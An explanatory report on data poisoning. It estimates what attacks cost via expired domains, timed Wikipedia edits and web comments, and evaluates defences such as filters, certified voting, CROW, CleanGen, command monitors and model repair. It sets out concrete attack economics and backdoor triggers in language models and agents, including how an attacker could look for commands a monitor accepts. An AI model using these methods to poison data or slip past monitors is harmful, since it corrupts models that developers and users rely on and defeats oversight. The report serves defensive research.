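Carlini and colleagues estimated what it costs to control part of an existing dataset. Datasets such as LAION-400M consist of captions and the web addresses of the matching images, and each user has to download the images. Some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can decide what later users download from it.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for less than $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could control between 0.01% and 0.61%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M, another collection of images and captions, was vulnerable on the day of its release. Its developers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could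 buy for under $1,000.

The price per image rises with the size of the attack, because a sensible attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, $60 buys control of about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each, and $1,000 buys control of about 204,000 at 0.5 cents each.

Buying domains takes very little of the attacker's time. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download will include the poison. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests for a year. They counted at least ten downloads a month of LAION-400M and at least 29 a month of CC-3M, a smaller dataset from 2018. At these rates, an attacker would wait days or weeks for someone to download the poison. The wait for someone to train on it is unknown, because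 the logs don't record what people did with their downloads. The age of CC-3M suggests that people may still be training on a poisoned dataset years later. The main continuing cost is the yearly fee for the domains.

They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, all on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, or about $100 per target. The model trained on this copy misclassified 60% of the targets as intended.

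These prices do not apply to text corpora. Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most of the web text in open pretraining corpora, stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain cannot change the copies already archived and has to wait for the next crawl. Image datasets have also become harder to attack. After Carlini's team warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes, fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, though checking them is optional. The team looked for signs of such attacks on CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none.

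### An hour on Wikipedia

An attacker pays no fee to poison Wikipedia but has to time the edit well. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes. However, datasets use official snapshots of Wikipedia, and an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia took these snapshots twice a month on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot on average, and that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

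The researchers estimated from these figures that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They based all of these estimates on public edit histories and made no edits themselves.

Poisoned text does not have to stay up as long on Wikipedia as on an expired domain, but the attacker has to fit the work into a much shorter period. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned pages into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. A snapshot takes nearly a day to complete, so the attacker would have to make an edit every 22 seconds throughout. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below their estimate. The attacker also could not easily build up poisoned pages over several months, because editors would have reverted most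 of the earlier edits before the next snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that would give editors more time to catch malicious edits. If Wikipedia took its snapshot in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure it was included. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles, unless the attacker used other accounts to restore deleted edits. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. That would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, so an attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same number through.

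### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia provides only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues examined a route into the rest of the web, the comment sections of ordinary sites. Their estimate that poison has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus is the product of three probabilities:

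3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

In a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. When poisoned comments replaced real ones, 71.9% of the poisoned comments remained after plain text was extracted from the pages. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality.

An attacker would need to search roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, but most of those pages have no comment section. A comment on one of the remaining pages has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accept posts without an account, and the study does not estimate how long it would take to register on the others.

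The estimate of 6,300 may also be too low. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the 250 documents in Souly's experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post over 200,000.

The type of poison also matters because some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, comments that favoured one company over another kept their claim in 65.3% of cases, but gibberish attacks survived in only 1.2%. The figure of 250 documents comes from a gibberish attack, so it can't simply be combined with the survival rate of fluent comments.

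The study is less complete as a measure of time. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into pages that Common Crawl had already collected, to avoid harming real websites. A real comment would have to survive moderation until the crawler's next visit, and they didn't estimate how likely that is or how long it would take. Hu and colleagues cite the study as showing that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. That is fair for text extraction and filtering, but Graf and colleagues didn't test whether comments stay online long enough to be crawled.

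Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the extra preparation time did not significantly improve survival. The filters apply to whole pages, so the wording of one comment probably makes little difference. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Buying advertisements doesn't get poisoned text into a corpus either. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Browsers load most advertisements separately from the page, so the text a crawler saves does not include them.

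### Cheap text and optimised text

For many attacks, writing the poison costs very little. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied false medical claims. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that share is one million tokens, which a commercial language model can write for between a dollar and a few tens of dollars. Even if the attack needed the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the text would probably cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

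That price covers only preparation. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes the attack as a simulation in which the researchers implanted the false information in a popular training dataset. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that most of the medical concepts in that dataset, The Pile, come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts. An outsider would find it much harder to get a false claim into a research archive than into a comment section. But the names of specific medicines were among the rarest concepts, so false claims about some of them might compete with little accurate text.

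Text that a computer optimises for its effect on training costs far more to prepare. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) develops such text for a benign purpose, to let a dataset's owner check whether somebody has trained a model on the dataset. The model learns to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The researchers search for text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret prompt and response, so that training on the text moves the model towards giving that response.

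The search requires a clean model, which the attacker must train or obtain. Bouaziz and colleagues report that training took 8, 32 or 128 GPU-hours, depending on the model's size. These figures probably refer to the short runs in which they tested the poison. The clean models used to create the poison were trained on more data. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, training them took roughly the time shown in the last column.

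| Model size | Reported GPU-hours | Tokens in test run | Tokens for clean model | Estimated GPU-hours for clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 8 | 5 billion | 100 billion | 160 |
| 360M | 32 | 5 billion | 20 billion | 128 |
| 1.4B | 128 | 10 billion | 20 billion | 256 |

At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $250 to $500, plus the cost of the search, which they don't report separately. The same clean model can be used for many secrets, but each secret in the main experiments needed its own set of about 16,000 optimised tokens. A computer can generate the random tokens for Souly's 250 gibberish documents in about a second. A GPU generating 2,000 tokens a second would take 14 hours to produce Hu's half a million fluent documents, which contain about 100 million tokens.

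The one advantage of the extra computing is that a developer who searches the corpus for the secret prompt or response will find nothing. But planting the secret directly was more effective, and the optimised text is such obvious nonsense that a standard quality classifier marked every sample as low quality. The test for success was also weak. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which does not mean the model would normally produce it. An outsider trying to get text through a developer's filters would currently do better with fluent documents, which take less computing to produce.

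Poison made with the more expensive 1.4-billion-parameter clean model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a clean model of the smallest size. The attacker also has to know the target's tokenizer and architecture, and Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the poison works with a different tokenizer.

### Hours of work

Carlini's, Graf's and Bouaziz's teams estimated prices, survival rates and computing time, but not the hours a person would spend on an attack, including registering accounts, replacing deleted posts and checking what a crawler had collected. This labour is therefore far less well measured than the number of poisoned examples. For Souly's gibberish backdoor, experiments put the number of documents needed between 101 and 250, but placing them could plausibly take an afternoon or several months.

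Researchers could measure some of these durations without harming anyone. They could publish harmless, identifiable text on websites they own and record how long it takes to appear in Common Crawl and then in open training corpora. A secret like the one in *Winter Soldier* might reveal when a finished model had trained on the text, if the text survived filtering. These tests would measure exposure and the wait for training, but not how long a comment lasts on a site with active moderators. Measuring that would require the site owner's cooperation.

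## How much a defence raises the cost of an attack

The total labour behind a poisoning attack is poorly measured, but a defender can judge a defence without knowing that total. A filter that forces the attacker to publish twice as many pages doubles the work that scales with the number of pages, whether each page takes a minute or a day.

### Two measures of disruption

A defence can lower an attack's success at a fixed budget or raise the budget the attack needs for a fixed level of success. The cost ratio measures the second effect. It is the budget required with the defence divided by the budget required without it.

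The two measures can rank the same defences differently. Suppose one developer uses a filter that removes half of all poisoned documents. Another trains on all the documents but checks the model's outputs, which blocks 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The table gives invented success rates for the same attack against each developer.

| Poisoned documents | No defence | Filter | Output check |
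|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 200 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 400 | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 800 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 99% | 60% |

With 800 poisoned documents, the output check looks far better than the filter, because the attack succeeds 59% of the time against the output check and 90% of the time against the filter. But the filter looks slightly better when we compare how many documents the attack needs to succeed 50% of the time. The filter raises that number from 200 to 400, a ratio of 2, while the output check raises it to roughly 365, a ratio of about 1.8. At a 90% success rate, the output check looks better again, because the attack never succeeds that often against it, no matter how many documents are used.

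A study that tested the filter only at 1,600 documents would find that it lowered success by one percentage point, and researchers might dismiss a defence that doubles the attacker's work. Researchers can also easily overrate a defence when success rises steeply with the number of poisoned examples. A filter that removed a third of the 23 poisoned examples in Lelle's experiment would cut success from 92% to about 31%, but the attacker could restore the original rate by adding a dozen more examples.

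An attack's success at a fixed budget is the better measure if the defender can limit the attacker's budget, for instance with a quota for each contractor. The open web has no such limit, so the factor by which a defence increases the effort an attack takes is more informative there.

### What a filter does to the budget

The cost ratio of a filter is easy to derive if the filter treats each poisoned document independently. Let m be the number of poisoned documents that must reach training and r the share that the filter removes. If the attacker submits B documents, B(1 − r) survive on average. Setting this equal to m gives

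B = m / (1 − r),

so the cost ratio is 1/(1 − r). An attack that needs 250 survivors requires 2,500 documents if the filter removes 90% of them, and 25,000 if it removes 99%. The step from 90% to 99% looks small, but it multiplies the attacker's work by ten, just as the step from no filter to 90% did.

Poisoned web pages must also be crawled. If each page has a chance p of being collected and the filter removes a fraction r of the collected pages, the attacker must publish m / [p(1 − r)] pages for m to survive. With p at 30% and r at 90%, the attacker must publish about 8,300 pages for 250 to survive. The filter still multiplies the number of pages needed by 10, because p raises that number by the same factor with or without the filter.

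These figures are averages, so an attacker who published 2,500 pages would have fewer than 250 survive about half the time. Publishing about 2,700 would raise the chance that at least 250 survive to 90%.

The calculation changes if the filter catches similar documents together. Suppose the attacker writes 2,500 pages from one template and the filter has a 90% chance of detecting the template. On average 250 pages still survive, but either all of them do or none do, so the attack fails nine times out of ten. Publishing more pages from the same template doesn't help. With 250 pages per template, the attacker needs 22 templates for a 90% chance that at least one gets through. That is 5,500 pages, twice as many as if the filter caught each page independently. Deduplication has a similar effect because it can reduce hundreds of near-copies to a single document.

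The effect of combining two filters depends on how much they overlap. If each removes 90% of the poisoned examples independently of the other, only 1% get past both, so the attacker needs 100 times as many to get the same number through. The second filter adds nothing if it relies on the same signs as the first and catches the same documents.

An attacker who adapts can make the filter much less effective than the formula suggests. Suppose that gibberish documents need 250 survivors and the filter removes 99% of them, while a more fluent design needs 1,000 survivors but loses only 20%. The attacker would have to submit 25,000 gibberish documents or 1,250 fluent ones, and would choose the fluent ones. The true cost ratio is 1,250/250, or 5, although a test on gibberish alone would put it at 100. In general, for designs j with required budgets mⱼ and removal rates rⱼ, it is

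min [mⱼ / (1 − rⱼ)] / min mⱼ.

The difference between designs can be large. Graf and colleagues measured how often poisoned text survived when a language model rewrote web text. Their survival rates imply that, to offset the rewriting, an attacker would need about 83 times as many poisoned examples for gibberish, but only 1.5 times as many for comments that favoured a company.

The formula also leaves out what the developer learns from the documents the filter catches. An attacker who submits 25,000 documents and loses 24,750 has given the developer a large sample of the attack. If an employee examines those documents and recognises the trigger, the developer can delete every document that contains it, including those the filter missed.

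### Votes that a few poisoned examples cannot change

The measured ratio of the effort an attack takes with a filter to the effort it takes without one holds only for attacks that somebody has tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by training many classifiers, each on a separate part of the data, and having them all vote on every new input. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, determines which part the example goes in. The number depends only on that example, so adding poison can't move any other example to a different part.

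Adding or deleting one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the leading answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

added or deleted examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one from the lead.

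Suppose 32 of 50 classifiers label a photograph "plane", 12 label it "bird" and 6 choose other classes, with ties going to "plane". "Plane" leads "bird" by 20 votes, so the certificate is 10 poisoned images. At worst, ten poisoned images could turn ten "plane" votes into "bird" votes, leaving a 22–22 tie that "plane" wins. An eleventh could make it 23 to 21 for "bird". If ties went to "bird", the certificate would be 9.

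An altered image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The certificate of 10 therefore covers only five altered images. The certificate is also deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that a single poisoned image can control a classifier.

With k classifiers, the certificate cannot exceed k/2. More classifiers allow larger certificates, but each classifier then has less training data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add or delete while the system still guaranteed correct answers for half of the test images.

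| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy without poison | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 56% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee and lowered accuracy. Each classifier then trained on about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time, so few answers won the vote by a large margin.

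The guarantees were much stronger against an attacker who could change only labels. In that case every classifier can learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger alone would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the vote count applies to any input. Finite Aggregation, an extension introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example to train several classifiers and gives stronger guarantees.

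### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Levine and Feizi's certificates depend on their method, and a better one might tolerate more poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer a given input accurately, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant. It covers attackers who know how the clean data is distributed and can add or remove examples.

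If N/n examples in a dataset of N are poisoned, a random draw of n examples, the minimum needed to learn the task, contains one poisoned example on average, so even that minimum is likely to be contaminated. By this intuition, a task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn would tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones in a dataset of 50,000, and 100 in a dataset of 100,000.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with a more general argument. Suppose two possible worlds have different correct answers, but their distributions of training examples differ by only 1%. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker who changes about 1% of the data can make one world's data look exactly like the other's, so no learner can reliably give the right answer. The attacker must therefore corrupt a larger share of the data when a task takes fewer examples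 to learn.

The rule has been proved for several simplified tasks. In one, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to find each group's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by changing about 1/k of the data. The rule has also been proved for a task that requires pure memorisation and for classes that form round clusters of equal spread. It is still a conjecture for realistic tasks.

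If the conjecture is right, voting among separately trained classifiers is already close to the best possible defence. If each classifier needs n examples, the developer can train N/n classifiers from N examples, and the certificate grows in proportion to the number of classifiers. Further progress would have to come from learning methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by automatically varying the training images, for example by altering their colours, so that each classifier learned more from its share of the data. The certified number of poisoned images roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

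The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may therefore overestimate the power of attacks meant to damage a model's answers in general, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to damage the answers to many inputs at once.

### Why a larger dataset helps only a defended model

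The conjecture implies that tolerance grows with the dataset, while Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough whatever the dataset's size. Both can be true because the conjecture is about the most poisoning that any defence could tolerate, and Souly's models had no defence. A single model trained on all the data learns from every poisoned document, and extra clean text hardly weakens what it learns about a rare trigger. If the developer instead divides the data into parts of a fixed size and trains a separate voting model on each, a larger dataset produces more models, and the same 250 documents can affect a smaller proportion of the votes.

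Suppose a developer trains each model on 10 billion tokens. Souly's largest dataset, which has 260 billion tokens, would be enough for 26 models, and the certificate could cover at most 13 poisoned documents. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would be enough for 1,500 models, and the certificate could cover up to 750. If nearly all the models agreed on an answer, that would be enough to guarantee that the 250 poisoned documents could not change it.

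The protection would probably be much greater than the certificate guarantees. The certificate assumes that one document can corrupt a model, but in Souly's experiments even 100 failed. If each of the 1,500 models needed more than 100 poisoned documents, corrupting half of them would take over 75,000, at least 300 times as many as an attack on a single model. The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed, which makes undefended training vulnerable, would then help the defender.

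Few developers would accept this trade-off. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10 billion tokens suit a model of about 500 million parameters. The developer would therefore have 1,500 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

In this line of work, Wang and Feizi's temporal guarantee for news headlines comes closest to a certificate for a language model. The models could in principle produce free text by voting on each token, but the guarantee for a whole answer would only be as strong as its closest vote. If 199 tokens won by hundreds of votes and one won by two, a single poisoned document might change that token and everything after it.

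### Defences tested on language models

Most of the evidence about defences for language models comes from experiments, and researchers seldom report how many times more effort an attack takes when a defence is in place. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov provide one of the few direct measurements, a three- to fivefold increase for simpler classifiers. Other studies usually apply a defence to a model that is already poisoned and report how much of the attack's effect remains.

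In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 models to speak negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They varied the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples, using 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Such high rates are possible because the attacker in their study is the company that builds the model.

The experiments tested two defences that require no knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, because triggered inputs tend to cause abrupt changes. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the trusted model's choice.

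The table shows the results for the most effective negative attack, which used poisoned answers written by GPT-4. Another language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over the three topics. The target model scored 0.13 before the attack.

| Share of examples poisoned | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
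| 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, CROW removed about a quarter of the added negativity, but at the higher rates the models were more negative after CROW than before it. A test at 5% alone would have missed this increase. Das and colleagues suggest that a higher rate embeds the backdoor more firmly, which could explain why CROW fails to remove it but not why negativity rises.

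CROW left one backdoor intact but worked against a weaker attack, which used plain fine-tuning on answers from Llama-2 itself. The weaker attack had almost no effect until all the examples were poisoned. Its score then reached 0.42, and CROW reduced it to 0.11.

These results are not enough to calculate the factor by which CROW raises the poisoning rate the stronger attack needs. Without CROW, the attack was already at full strength at 5%, so the rate it needs is somewhere below that. The attack also worked at 5% with CROW in place. An experiment would have to include much lower rates to show whether CROW raises the required rate at all.

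The attack worked with 5% of the examples poisoned, but with CleanGen it failed even at 100%, so no share of poison was enough to overcome this defence. Das and colleagues also tested a version that joined the biased text to a normal answer, to make the backdoor harder to remove. With all the examples poisoned, this version scored 0.54 after CROW and 0.13 with CleanGen.

However, CleanGen had an unusually good reference because its trusted model was the same Llama-2 model before the attack. A defender who has that model could use it instead of the suspect one, unless the fine-tuning also added something valuable. If the poison entered during pretraining, a clean version of the model might not exist, and a different trusted model's outputs would differ from the suspect model's for many reasons unrelated to the poison.

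The most practical defence in *SilentCall* is a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it and leaves the model unchanged. A small classifier picks out dangerous commands, and a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise others.

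The number of poisoned examples has little effect on whether such a monitor blocks an attack. Adding thousands more makes the agent attempt the command more reliably, but the monitor still blocks it. If the attacker finds a command that the monitor accepts, no extra examples are needed. The ratio of examples needed with the monitor to examples needed without it is therefore unlimited for a blocked command and 1 for an accepted one, and the attacker's additional effort goes into finding a command that the monitor accepts.

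*SilentCall* also looks for the backdoor by sampling at high temperature, where a poisoned agent sometimes runs the hidden command without its trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command untriggered on about 1.3% of ordinary prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and on about 0.7% after one form of reinforcement learning. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but if it is real, an attacker can roughly halve the signal this test relies on by using that form of reinforcement learning.

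Souly's experiments with corrective examples showed that clean retraining can also remove a backdoor, but they included too few amounts of poison to establish how much more an attacker would need.

### What the defender pays

A defence that multiplies the effort an attack takes may still not be worth using if it weakens the model or needs much more computing. CROW lowered the Llama-2 models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 46% before the attack to about 40% for the GPT-4-based backdoor and 32% for plain fine-tuning. Guessing gives 25%, so the second model lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. CleanGen left the scores almost unchanged but, according to Das and colleagues, doubles the computing overhead because both models must be in memory.

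Filters remove some clean text along with the poisoned documents. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents and 20% of clean ones, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents and the developer must collect 1.25 times as much text. The filters in Graf's comment study were far less selective, rejecting pages with their original comments almost as often as pages with poisoned comments.

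*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured the burden on the defender more systematically, for image classifiers. A repair could lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and it counted as successful if the backdoor then worked on no more than 5% of triggered images. The paper's repair method freezes one copy of the suspect model and trains another on trusted images. The second copy must stay accurate and keep similar weights, but represent each class as differently as possible from the frozen copy. This tends to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

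On CIFAR-10, 500 trusted images, equal in number to 1% of the training set, were enough to repair the models from all six existing attacks tested. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.23 million photographs, the repair took 2.5%, or about 31,000 images. With only 1%, the simplest attack still worked 20% of the time.

They also varied the number of poisoned images. Without a defence, 5 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 gave an ASR of 69%, and 20 gave 99%. Levine and Feizi's typical certificate of nine changes would cover the 5-image attack but not the 20-image one. Repairing the model lowered its accuracy by about 1 point when it had been poisoned with 10 images, and by nearly 2 points with 2,000. Since 20 images were enough without the repair and 2,000 were not enough with it, the repair multiplied the number of poisoned images this attack needs by more than 100.

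More poison also made the attack easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector searches for a pattern that fools the suspect model but not its repaired copy. It rated a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one 56% of the time with 5 poisoned images and 80% of the time with 20, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who adds poison to withstand repair is therefore more likely to be discovered, and the defender may then discard the model.

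The cost ratio of 100 did not hold against an attacker who adapted. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack that divides its trigger into several parts. With 1,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was still at least 35% after repair, even when the defender had trusted images equal to 5% of the training set. However, the detector easily recognised the poisoned models. With CLIP, a much larger model that links images and text, completely removing some backdoors lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, but detection was again reliable.

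The amount of trusted data a language model would need is uncertain. If it needed 1% of the training data, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would have to vet 150 billion, more than the entire corpora that Zhang's and Hu's teams used. But the amount may not grow with the dataset, and a defender who knows which behaviour to correct may need very little trusted data, as the roughly 100 corrective examples in Souly's GPT-3.5 experiment suggest.
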